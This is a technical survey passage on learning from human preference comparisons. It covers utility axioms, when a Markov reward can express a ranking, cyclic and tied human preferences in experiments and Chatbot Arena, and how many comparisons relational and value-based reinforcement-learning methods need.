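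Two numbers could also replace the penalty of −60 for a death in the chemotherapy study. A learner that compared death rates first and side effects second would need no exchange rate between them. But it would accept any amount of toxicity to prevent one death in a million. Side effects would also rarely influence its choice, since two treatments seldom have exactly the same death rate. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that such rules suit only objectives that nobody would trade off, which may be uncommon.

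### Preferences that mixing can reverse

Win probability falls outside the theorem because it can produce cycles, as it does with P, Q and R. It also violates consistency. P beats Q by a margin of 1/9, but when each is mixed equally with R, P's mixture loses to Q's. The four equally likely contests between the mixtures are P against Q, P against R, R against Q and R against R, with margins of 1/9, −1/9, −1/9 and 0, which average −1/36.

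The existence of a von Neumann winner must therefore be proved separately, and unlike the policy in the theorem, the winner may have to randomise. Win probability against one fixed opponent avoids these problems because it is a form of expected utility and satisfies all four axioms.

Limits on risk can also reverse a preference. Suppose the expert wants as many smooth handovers as possible, but accepts drops in at most 10% of runs. Only the firm grip meets this limit, so it is better than the light grip. Now suppose each grip is mixed equally with the firm grip. Mixing the firm grip with itself changes nothing, so handovers are still smooth 50% of the time. Mixing the light grip with the firm grip gives smooth handovers 65% of the time and drops the bottle exactly 10% of the time, so this mixture is better than the firm grip alone. The best policy must randomise to use all the permitted risk.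 Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that such limits violate both independence and continuity.

Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes two ways to combine scores on multiple objectives into one utility. A commuter who cares about average travel time over many months can apply a utility function to the average scores. A patient who will receive a treatment only once should instead apply the function to the scores of each possible outcome, then average the resulting utilities to get the expected utility.

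If the utility function applies to average scores, a finite problem may have no best policy even at the start. Suppose two actions score 0 and 1, and the utility rises with the average score but falls to zero when the average is exactly 1. Every policy then has a value, but the agent can always improve on a policy whose average is below 1 by choosing the second action more often while keeping the average below 1.

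Rodriguez-Soto gives conditions that rule out such cases. The same paper introduces a *quasi-representative* utility, which has the same best policies as the expert's preferences but may rank the other policies differently. A learner that only needs a good final policy may therefore be able to use a utility that does not fully represent the expert's preferences.

### When trajectories are incomparable

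Dominance satisfies transitivity and independence but not completeness, because it does not rank the firm grip against the light grip. Both grips are therefore optimal by Drago and colleagues' definition, but neither is optimal by Colaço Carr and colleagues' definition.

Incomparable trajectories cause a problem even before the learner considers policies, because a single utility cannot express incomparability. Drago and colleagues therefore give each trajectory several utilities, and rank one trajectory above another only if it scores at least as high on every one.

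The smallest number of utilities that can represent a ranking is its *order dimension*. This is the smallest number of total orders that agree with one another on exactly those comparisons the expert has made. Take again the drop A, the rough handover B, the slow one C and the perfect one D. The orders D, B, C, A and D, C, B, A disagree only about B and C, so the order dimension is two. Numbering each order from the bottom gives these utilities:

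| Trajectory | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| A | 0 | 0 |

Finding the smallest number of utilities is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Drago and colleagues add that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a reasonable approximation.

They propose a faster method that may use more utilities than necessary. It divides the trajectories into as few *chains* as possible, where a chain is a set in which the expert can compare every pair. For each chain, it builds a total order that puts the chain's members above any trajectories incomparable with them. The number of utilities equals the size of the largest set of mutually incomparable trajectories. In their example with seven trajectories, the method produces three total orders, but two utilities are enough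 because the first two orders already agree on exactly the expert's comparisons.

Extra utilities do not determine how large the gaps between utility values should be. The gambling policy produces a drop or a perfect handover with equal probability, while the steady policy produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. With the utilities in the table, both policies average 1.5 on each utility. If B's utilities were 2.9 and 2 and C's were 2 and 2.9, the ranking of trajectories would be the same, but the steady policy would average 2.07 on each utility and be clearly better. The learner could add the two utilities to get a single best policy, but it would then have to rank B against C or call them equally good, and the expert did neither.

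### Which preferences a Markov reward can express

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis cannot encode goals that involve incomparability. Bowling and colleagues tried to identify every condition the hypothesis requires.

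The four axioms are enough if the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before. The reward is then the amount by which the step raises the utility of the run so far. But standard algorithms need a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. This requires a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Suppose the same step t comes before either of two futures, A and B. The axiom requires that this multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on A or B:

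u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

The axiom itself mentions only preferences between gambles. When γ(t) is 1, for example, the expert must find these two gambles equally good:

- a 50% chance of t followed by A, and a 50% chance of B alone
- a 50% chance of t followed by B, and a 50% chance of A alone.

Both gambles give t, A and B the same chances, and differ only in which future t delays. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward r, with discount factor γ, expresses them:

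u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where h is the rest of the run. They have also formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

The expert who wants the robot to approach and release on the same side violates the fifth axiom if the state does not record the side of approach. Changing that side reverses the preference between releasing on the left and on the right, but a factor γ(t) can only weaken or remove a preference. Adding the side of approach to the state solves the problem. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no Markov reward, and gives efficient algorithms for checking whether a task has one.

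Bowling and colleagues also attribute the difficulty with the variance penalty to the fifth axiom, and suggest the same remedy, a richer state. This can allow some reward to produce the plan that was best at the start, but the penalty also violates independence. With a penalty of four times the variance, a guaranteed total of 1 ranks above a guaranteed 0. If each is replaced by an equal chance of itself or 0, the first scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5 and ranks below the second, which still scores 0. No reward can reproduce this whole ranking, whatever information the state includes.

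Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the expressions of a language and preferences to their meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing until some rule connects rewards to preferences. Under the rule Bowling and colleagues use for policies that may run indefinitely, one policy is at least as good as another if, from some point on, the histories it produces are always at least as good. Abel and Ho call this rule natural but only one of several possible choices. They cite work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that can handle goals such as keeping a total within a given range. Whether the reward hypothesis holds therefore depends partly on what one allows a reward to mean.

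### Fitting a Markov reward to a ranking

If no Markov reward expresses a ranking exactly, the learner can look for one that comes close. For a total order, Drago and colleagues choose a utility for every trajectory and a reward for every combination of step, state and action, all at once. They minimise

the sum over all trajectories of (utility − total reward)²,

subject to three constraints: the best trajectory has utility 1, the worst has utility 0, and each trajectory's utility is at least ε higher than that of the next one down. This is a *quadratic programme*, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. For a partial order, they do the same for each of several utilities.

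Let η* be the smallest achievable error. Drago and colleagues prove that optimising the reward instead of the utility lowers expected utility by at most 2√η*, or 2√(mη*) in total when there are m utilities.

If the robot does not remember its approach and ε = 0.1, right–right has utility 1 and both mixtures have utility 0. The programme gives left–left the lowest utility it can, 0.1, because a Markov reward can approximate this value most closely.

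| Approach and release | Utility | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right–right | 1 | 0.725 |
| Left–left | 0.1 | −0.175 |
| Either mixture | 0 | 0.275 |

Each total is off by 0.275, so η* is 4 × 0.275² ≈ 0.30, and the bound on the loss is 1.1. That is more than the whole range of utilities, so the bound gives no information. The robot actually loses nothing if it controls its approach, because right–right has the highest total reward. But if it ends up on the left by accident, the reward will lead it to release on the right, the outcome the expert likes least.

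The bound can be tightened. The error in an average over trajectories cannot exceed the largest error on any single trajectory, so the loss is at most twice that largest error, or 0.55 here. The gap between this bound and the published one grows with the number of trajectories. If 10,000 trajectories each had an error of 0.05, the published bound would be 10 and the tighter one 0.1.

The programme also needs a variable for every trajectory, which rules it out for most tasks of realistic length. A smaller flaw is that the published formula for the best rewards inverts a matrix that has no inverse when a run has two or more steps, because adding a constant to every first-step reward and subtracting it from every second-step reward leaves all totals unchanged. A pseudo-inverse, the standard substitute, fixes this.

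Even a perfect fit would not show that the reward matches the expert's preferences between policies. In the simplest version of the bottle task, each run has one step, so every utility is a Markov reward. All compatible utilities therefore fit with no error, including ones that rank the firm and light grips differently.

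## Whether human comparisons fit a single numerical scale

A value-based learner puts all behaviour on one numerical scale, but human comparisons may not fit such a scale. One person's preferences may form a cycle, or the person may find some options incomparable. Several people may each rank the options consistently, yet their majority preferences may form a cycle. People may also judge consistently, but by something other than the sum of rewards.

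### Cycles in one person's choices

The best-known evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences comes from Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*. Tversky used five gambles in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. Someone might choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, whose chances differ only slightly, but choose the better chance of winning when comparing the two extremes. These choices would form a cycle. Tversky selected eight participants from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles. They chose between each pair of gambles 20 times and could not answer that two gambles were equally good.

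People do not always make the same choice when asked again, so Tversky tested a condition called *weak stochastic transitivity*. If a person chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, the person should also choose A over C at least half the time. Tversky concluded that some participants violated this condition. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes two reanalyses that disagree. Iverson and Falmagne found in 1985 that only one violation was statistically significant under the correct test. In 2005, a Bayesian analysis by Myung and colleagues supported Tversky's conclusion.

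Regenwetter and colleagues also object to weak stochastic transitivity itself. They imagine a professor who always chooses the nearest of three meeting places but teaches in a different building on each of three days. The professor's rankings on those days are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Over many weeks, the professor chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. These choices violate the condition, although the professor's ranking is transitive every day.

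They therefore test whether choices could come from a mixture of transitive rankings. Whenever someone ranks A above B and B above C, they also rank A above C, so the choice rates must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The professor's rates give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which just meets the limit. For up to five options, the mixture model requires only conditions of this kind. In Tversky's data, six of the eight participants had choice rates that violated at least one condition, but the violation was statistically significant for only one of them.

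In a new experiment, 18 students made the same kind of choice with three sets of gambles, again 20 times per pair and without screening. Only two of the 54 datasets showed a significant violation, and both came from the same student. With a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would produce two or three. A later study, *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, collected 15 choices per pair among artworks, brands and gambles, and most people's choices also fitted a probabilistic model of transitivity.

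These results support transitivity less than they appear to. Someone who truly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but answers against that preference a third of the time, would have exactly the same choice rates as the professor. Observing few cycles is also weak evidence of transitivity, because random ways of choosing often produce transitive choices among three options (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012). For example, tossing a coin for each of the three pairs produces a cycle only a quarter of the time.

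Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that failing to reject transitivity is not evidence for it. Toyoda's test instead assumes that transitivity fails and checks whether the data rule this out. With three options, if the better one in each pair wins 60% of the time, the test needs about 105 comparisons per pair to confirm transitivity at the 5% level. With Tversky's 20 comparisons per pair, it could confirm transitivity only if the best option beat the worst at least 15 times.

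The win rule offers another way to look for cycles in one person's choices, because someone who always picks the gamble more likely to give the better result would choose cyclically among gambles like P, Q and R. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) describes an experiment in which 100 people chose between gambles in 11 such sets of three. Some choices appeared to break both weak stochastic transitivity and the condition above. Butler and Pogrebna concluded that the cycles were real preferences, but Birnbaum objects that these two tests cannot properly compare transitive and intransitive models when people's preferences vary.

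Even if everyone's preferences are transitive at every moment, a fixed utility may not fit their choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds around any cycle must add up to zero, but the professor's add up to 3 × ln 2, or about 2.1. A value-based learner could fit the professor's choices if the day were recognized as relevant and included in the state, since on any given day those choices follow a single scale, distance.

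### Ties and incomparability

Experiments that force a choice cannot detect incomparability, but many language-model datasets record ties. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two language models, 29.4% of the comparisons in one release were ties, according to *TODO* (2024). In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 and found that ties made up 35% of votes between unrelated models and 44% of votes between versions of the same model.

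A tie can mean several things. In the four-day evaluation described in *RSI Arena* (2026), visitors cast 1,291 valid votes, of which 12% were for a tie and 10% were for "both are bad". Many ties probably occur because the answers are about equally good. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that Arena ties are most common between closely matched models, and that the tie rate has a correlation of −0.575 with the winning margin.

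None of these figures measures incomparability. Measuring it would require making one of two tied answers slightly but noticeably better, then checking whether the person still had no preference. Versions of the same model are likely to differ in only a few details, so incomparability is a less plausible explanation for ties between them than for ties between unrelated models.

How the learner treats ties also changes the scale. Suppose 44% of votes are ties and one model wins 65% of the rest. If the learner discards the ties, the Bradley–Terry gap is 0.62. If it counts each tie as half a win for each model, the gap is 0.34. The same model is ahead in both cases, but counting the ties nearly halves the gap.

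### A majority cycle among three people

Suppose Ana, Bob and Carla each rank a brief, a detailed and a friendly answer to the same prompt. Their rankings follow an example in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025).

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | brief | friendly | detailed |
| Second | detailed | brief | friendly |
| Third | friendly | detailed | brief |

Ana and Bob prefer brief to detailed, Ana and Carla prefer detailed to friendly, and Bob and Carla prefer friendly to brief, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

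If the data contain every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same utility, because their results are symmetrical. It then predicts an even split on every pair, although each majority is two to one. If the data contain the brief–detailed pair twice as often as the others, the fitted utilities are no longer equal.

| Comparison | Actual preference rate | Prediction with equal sampling | Prediction with extra brief–detailed pairs |
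|---|---|---|---|
| Brief over detailed | 67% | 50% | 57% |
| Detailed over friendly | 67% | 50% | 47% |
| Friendly over brief | 67% | 50% | 47% |

The brief answer now has the highest utility, and a learner that maximised utility would always choose it, even though two of the three people prefer the friendly one. Nobody's opinion has changed, so the designer's choice of which pairs to show determined the winner.

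A single scale can also reverse a majority preference even when the preferences contain no cycle. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example with three answers. At one setting, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. Most people prefer A to each of the other answers, but the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. When all pairs are sampled equally, the model ranks answers by their total win rate, which is 128% for B (40% + 88%) and 120% for A (60% + 60%). Xing suggests that such patterns arise because people notice some differences more easily than others. If so, a rate near 50% may mean that an important difference was hard to see.

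### How common majority cycles are

Liu and colleagues prove that a reward model can reproduce all majority preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also show that if at least three people rank the responses under a standard random model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But that cycle may involve only three poor responses that no sensible policy would produce, and a value-based learner can tolerate it as long as its scale still identifies good responses.

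It is difficult to measure how often majorities cycle, because detecting a cycle requires several people to compare the same responses. Arena voters judge each pair of answers only once, so their votes can reveal cycles only between whole models. Xing found that the log-odds of Arena votes depart from a single scale by more than sampling noise can explain. This does not show that majorities cycle, because the log-odds in Xing's three-answer example also fail to add up to zero, even though A beats both other answers and B beats C.

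Bakshi and colleagues tested whether statistical models that can represent cycles predict Arena votes better. On votes held back from training, these and other flexible models reduced the average prediction loss by at most about 0.02% compared with the plain Bradley–Terry model. They did worse than it on unseen pairs of language models. If Arena majorities form cycles, the cycles are too weak or too rare to help much with prediction.

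Cycles are easier to measure when a language model is the judge. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that GPT-4-Turbo's judgements were generally less transitive when the compared models were closer in quality, and that GPT-3.5-Turbo's were even less transitive. This suggests that many cycles come from judges that cannot tell the answers apart. Other experiments create cycles on purpose. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes data in which A beats B on one quality, B beats C on another, and C beats A on a third. Such data are useful for testing algorithms, but not for estimating how often people's preferences cycle.

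Some developers of reward models accept that their data contain cycles and use a single scale anyway. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation of partly intransitive preferences. Its data pipeline combines human and model judgements, and screens for inconsistent comparisons before they can dominate training. It reached 93% agreement on objective tasks and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. Filtering out inconsistencies makes sense when they are mistakes, but it could also remove the disagreement between Ana, Bob and Carla, none of whom made a mistake.

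### The cost of combining different people

When people disagree, their comparisons can favor the response with the lower average rating, even if there are only two responses. Suppose each person rates responses from 0 to 1 and chooses between them according to a Bradley–Terry model that multiplies the difference in ratings by β = 5. If 30% of people rate response X at 1 and Y at 0, they choose X 99% of the time. If the other 70% rate X at 0 and Y at 0.2, they choose Y 73% of the time.

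Y wins 51% of comparisons, but its average utility is 0.14, compared with 0.30 for X. A single Bradley–Terry scale ranks Y first because it fits a mixture of strong and weak preferences as if they were one person's noisy answers. A von Neumann winner would also always select Y. The first group cares much more about the choice, but its members already choose X almost every time, so a stronger preference could barely raise X's win rate.

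Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss by its worst case. The *distortion* of a method is the highest possible ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the policy the method selects. If each person provides only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

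For β = 5, this is 2.5, so even with unlimited data, the best response can be worth about 2.5 times as much as the one the method selects.

Methods also differ in their distortion. When β is large and no penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy, the equilibrium method of Munos and colleagues has a distortion of about β/2, the lowest possible. A single Bradley–Terry reward model has a distortion of at least about β and at most on the order of β². If the policy must also stay close to a reference policy, the equilibrium method keeps its guarantee, but the reward model's distortion can grow exponentially with β. The reward model's distortion can even be unbounded if the method for choosing pairs makes some responses more likely to be compared with each other.

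A relational method has the better guarantee even on average utility, which is the value-based methods' own standard. But these guarantees concern worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues do not measure how often real preferences come close to them. Their proof also suggests a value-based remedy, which is to collect many comparisons of each pair from the same person, so that the learner could estimate each person's utilities and average them across people. With one anonymous comparison per person, the learner cannot determine who belongs to which group.

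### Summed reward or regret

People may instead use a single scale that the learning algorithm models incorrectly. Suppose two clips of a robot end before the handover. The robot has made equal progress in each, but in one the bottle is slipping from its grip. If rewards depend only on progress so far, both clips have the same total reward, although most people would prefer the one with a secure grip.

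Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare *regret*, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable effects, the regret of a clip is

the value of its first state − (the rewards earned + the value of its last state),

where a state's value is the highest total reward the agent could still earn from there. The slipping bottle lowers the value of the last state, so that clip has higher regret.

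To test this idea, they recruited people online to judge clips of a delivery van moving on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move usually cost a dollar or two, depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The participants learned these rules by reading instructions and driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, with the option to call two clips "the same" or answer "can't tell". The researchers excluded the "can't tell" answers and people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

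Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave the participant's actual answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for guessing. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

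The better model made less difference to the final policies. With about 180 or more training preferences, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model's policies were almost always slightly better. With between 18 and 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to improve the summed-reward model's performance, and without them it did worse than choosing actions at random.

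The experiment shows that people who know the rewards do not judge short clips only by the sum of those rewards. It does not show whether people's own goals fit a numerical scale, because participants applied a reward function they had been given. Regret is also a number, so the results favour one numerical scale, regret, over another, summed reward. The two scales rank complete runs the same way if the runs start in the same state and actions have predictable effects.

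When outcomes are random, comparisons based on regret can show which action is better on average even when comparisons of outcomes cannot. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. Someone who judges outcomes will rank winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Someone who judges by regret will prefer the safe action if the prize is 9 and the risky one if it is 11, even when the risky action happens to lose. If an expert judged the firm and light grips by regret, the comparisons would reveal which grip is better, but the expert would already have to know that.

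*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a learner that assumes people compare summed rewards when they actually compare regret. The learner then treats an action's *advantage*, its value minus that of the best available action, as a reward. If it learned the advantages exactly, this mistake would not change the best policy, because the best actions would score zero and all others below zero.

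### How well a single scale fits Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena gives each language model one Bradley–Terry score, so its votes are a large test of how well a single scale fits. Bakshi and colleagues found that the scale fits closely related models less well. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against other models implied only 60.3%.

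They measured this effect with a multiplier on the log-odds that the scores predict. Relative to unrelated models, the multiplier was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, with much more uncertainty. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that people judge similar answers on the few details that differ, which makes the better answer easier to recognise.

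Correcting for this hardly changed the ranking. On the larger dataset, the corrected and original scores had a rank correlation of 0.9999, and no two related models swapped places. The correction added only six parameters and brought the predicted odds between related models closer to the actual votes. Most of its overall improvement in prediction came from handling ties better. The single scale works well for finding the best model on the list.

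The sizes of the gaps are less reliable, and a learner that averages utilities depends on them. In the earlier example with 50 judges, the gap between an awkward handover and a drop was 1.38 times the gap between smooth and awkward, so the light grip ranked first. Suppose smooth and awkward handovers are similar enough to have a multiplier of 1.12, the smallest of the main Arena estimates, while awkward handovers and drops have none. Then the true gap between smooth and awkward is smaller than it appears, so the ratio rises to 1.55 and the firm grip ranks first.

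It is uncertain whether the same problem affects reward models. Arena scores compare models over many prompts, whereas a reward model scores individual answers to one prompt. The two answers in a training pair often come from the same language model, so they may be very similar. Bakshi and colleagues found a multiplier of 1.17 for such pairs in human comparisons of summaries, but found no clear effect when they used only the training portion of the data.

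## How many comparisons and how much computation each approach needs

Learning a policy takes comparisons from the expert, runs by the robot, and computation. Relational and value-based methods use these in different proportions. Even an imperfect numerical scale may be worth using if it saves the expert enough time.

### Fresh comparisons and reused ones

Suppose a learner has 20 candidate policies and asks an expert for 30 comparisons between each pair. Twenty policies form 190 pairs, so the expert makes 5,700 comparisons. If the learner then generates 20 new policies, it needs another 5,700, because the earlier comparisons were between runs of the old policies. Adding even one policy to the original 20 requires 600 more comparisons.

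This is how Wirth and colleagues explain why Busa-Fekete's race needs so many preferences. In *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) add that the race needs more preferences than Wilson and colleagues' method, which keeps all its past answers.

A value-based learner could instead collect 700 comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did for simulated robots, and fit one utility to all of them. It could then score another 20 or 1,000 policies without asking the expert anything more.

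A relational learner does not have to compare every pair. A knockout tournament picks a winner in 19 contests, which take 570 comparisons, although the winner may depend on the bracket if the policies form a cycle. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a general rate for K options of order K² log K comparisons to cover every pair by random sampling, and about K log K if pairs are chosen cleverly and preferences are transitive. With 20 options, seeing all 190 pairs takes about 1,100 random draws on average, but quicksort can rank the options with about 70 noise-free comparisons.

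A relational learner can also reuse answers if it models preferences between trajectories, as Munos and colleagues do for language models, but it then has more to learn. If 20 features describe each trajectory, a linear utility has 20 weights, while a preference model with a separate weight for each pair of features has 190.

### Three ways to compare two grips

The firm and light grips show how much such models save. Suppose smooth, awkward and dropped handovers have utilities of 4, 2 and −2, and the expert prefers one handover to another with probability 1/2 plus one twelfth of the difference in their utilities. The expert then prefers smooth to awkward 67% of the time, awkward to dropped 83% of the time, and smooth to dropped every time. The expected utilities are 3 for the firm grip and 2.8 for the light grip, so the firm grip wins 51.7% of direct comparisons.

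Suppose the robot already knows from its own runs how often each grip produces each handover. The table shows roughly how many comparisons the robot needs before a 95% confidence interval excludes a tie between the grips.

| Method | What the learner estimates | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Compare runs of the two grips | one win rate | 3,450 |
| Model preferences between handovers | three preference rates | 1,530 |
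| Fit a utility to handovers | two utility gaps | 710 |

Direct comparison is inefficient because 40% of the pairs consist of two smooth handovers, which provide no information. The other two methods use only comparisons between different kinds of handover. Learning a utility takes fewer answers than learning the preference model because the utility gap between smooth and dropped handovers is the sum of the other two gaps. Most of the reduction in comparisons therefore comes from modelling handovers, and a smaller part from assuming a utility. Either model can also evaluate the late grip without further comparisons.

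### Errors in a reused utility

A mistaken result in a direct comparison affects only that comparison, but an error in a learned utility affects every policy that produces the misjudged behaviour. A learner that searches for high scores tends to find behaviours that the utility overrates. Suppose one of a robot's possible grips is worth 3 and all the others are worth 2, but the learned utility misjudges each of the others by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score among the inferior grips averages about 3.9 if there are 20 of them and about 5.2 if there are 1,000. With 1,000, the robot will almost certainly choose an inferior grip.

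Counting wins has a similar weakness, because a policy can win by luck. But each new candidate requires more comparisons, which keeps the pool of candidates small, and a rematch can show that the first win was luck.

Some later methods reuse answers even more. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe one that recalculates the rewards of all stored runs whenever the utility changes, which takes a lot of computation. Another uses the utility to label pairs that nobody has judged, if its prediction is confident enough. This requires fewer comparisons but can add the utility's mistakes to the training data. They also report a benchmark in which two utility-based methods, including the one by Christiano and colleagues, performed well only when the simulated expert made no errors.

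Collecting more data does not always correct a wrong utility. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a learner first fits a reward function and then uses it to decide where to explore. The wrong reward function keeps the learner away from the situations that would expose the error, so the learner may never find a good policy. The paper's algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward function and the value estimates together, favouring optimistic combinations that fit the data.

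### Choosing actions by direct comparison

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives bounds for a method that compares actions without estimating a reward. The paper first shows that some assumption about rewards is necessary, because even noise-free comparisons can favour the policy with the lower average reward, or produce a cycle among policies, as with P, Q and R, so there may be no unique best policy.

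To rule this out, they assume that a policy with a higher expected reward wins more than half the time, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in reward. This holds if preference rates rise linearly with the difference between two runs' rewards, as in the grip example. It also holds if actions have predictable effects and the expert picks the better run at a fixed rate above one half.

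Xu and colleagues add that the assumption holds under the Bradley–Terry model. That is true if the model applies to the values of whole policies, but not always if it applies to single runs. With utilities of 4, 2 and −2, an expert who follows the model prefers the light grip's run 55% of the time, even though the firm grip has the higher expected utility.

Like preference-based policy iteration, their first algorithm uses a simulator to try actions in a state and then follow a policy. But it starts at the last step and works backwards, so the later steps always follow the best policy found so far. In each state, a dueling-bandit algorithm chooses which actions to compare and keeps the winner after enough comparisons.

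With S states, A actions and H steps, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best using on the order of H²SA/ε² comparisons, provided that larger differences in value produce larger winning margins. Any algorithm needs at least about SA/ε² comparisons in the worst case. Both bounds quadruple when ε is halved, and they differ by a factor of about H², or 25 for a five-step task.

Running a separate contest in each state takes far less work than comparing every policy. With 20 states and two actions in each, there are over a million deterministic policies but only 20 contests. The algorithm can treat the states separately because it assumes a hidden reward, although it never estimates that reward. Xu and colleagues don't use von Neumann winners, which need no hidden reward, because finding one usually means handling an exponential number of policies.

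Without a simulator, the robot first has to reach each state. The second algorithm gives it an artificial reward for doing so, then compares actions there. One version needs about S/H times as many comparisons as the other but about H/ε times fewer steps in the environment. For S = 20 states, H = 5 steps and ε = 0.1, that means four times as many comparisons and a fiftieth of the steps, counting only the leading terms and ignoring constants.

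### Learning a utility while acting

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the hidden reward instead. Their algorithm keeps one probability distribution over how the environment behaves and another over the reward for each state and action. In each round, it does the following:

1. Draw an environment and a reward function from these distributions, and calculate the best policy for them.
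2. Repeat the draw to get a second policy.
3. Run both policies and ask the expert which run was better.
4. Update both distributions using all the runs and answers so far.

When the learner is uncertain, the draws vary and the robot explores. As it becomes more certain, both policies approach the best one.

Their guarantee concerns *regret*, here the total reward lost during T steps compared with always following the best policy. They assume that a run's utility is the sum of its step rewards and that preference rates rise linearly with the difference in utility. Regret then approaches a rate of

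S · √(2AT · log A).

Halving the average loss per step therefore takes four times as many steps. But the rate applies only in the long run, and Xu and colleagues warn that the time before it applies could grow exponentially with H.

Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a later bound by Pacchiano and colleagues, which applies when the utility of a run is a weighted sum of d features of the whole run. If the learner knows how the environment behaves, regret after N rounds grows roughly as d√N, regardless of the number of states.

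### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) show how an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn from comparisons through an interface between the algorithm and the expert. The interface keeps a fixed reference run and a set of reward functions that fit the expert's answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward for a new run, the interface checks whether these functions give roughly the same difference in reward between the new run and the reference.

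If they agree, it returns a reward without asking the expert. If they disagree, it asks the expert for many comparisons between the new run and the reference, converts the share of wins into a utility gap, and removes the reward functions that no longer fit. The number of comparisons depends on how complex the reward function may be and does not grow with the number of runs. The algorithm needs no more runs than its guarantee for ordinary rewards requires. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) also attributes the small amount of human feedback needed in practice to efficient reward learning.

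In small problems where the expert compares single steps, including steps in different states, the interface needs on the order of

H²S²A² / (α²ε²)

comparisons. Here α is the smallest slope of the curve that converts utility gaps into preference rates. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the slope falls rapidly as the gap grows.

| Largest utility gap | Smallest slope α | 1/α² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 26 |
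| 5 | 0.0066 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 490 million |

When each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, two steps can differ by at most 1, but two ten-step runs can differ by 10. With a gap that large, nearly everyone prefers the same run, so it is hard to tell the gap's exact size from their answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the exponential growth in the number of comparisons comes partly from their proof, and that what matters may be how sharply preferences change with the gap at the sizes that actually occur.

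The repeated questions are harder to justify. One person who compares the same two runs a hundred times is unlikely to give a hundred independent answers. A hundred people could, but they may disagree because they want different things. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about ranking K runs at once, which in theory can reduce the number of questions by a factor of about K. The calculation treats copies of the same pair in one ranking as independent comparisons.

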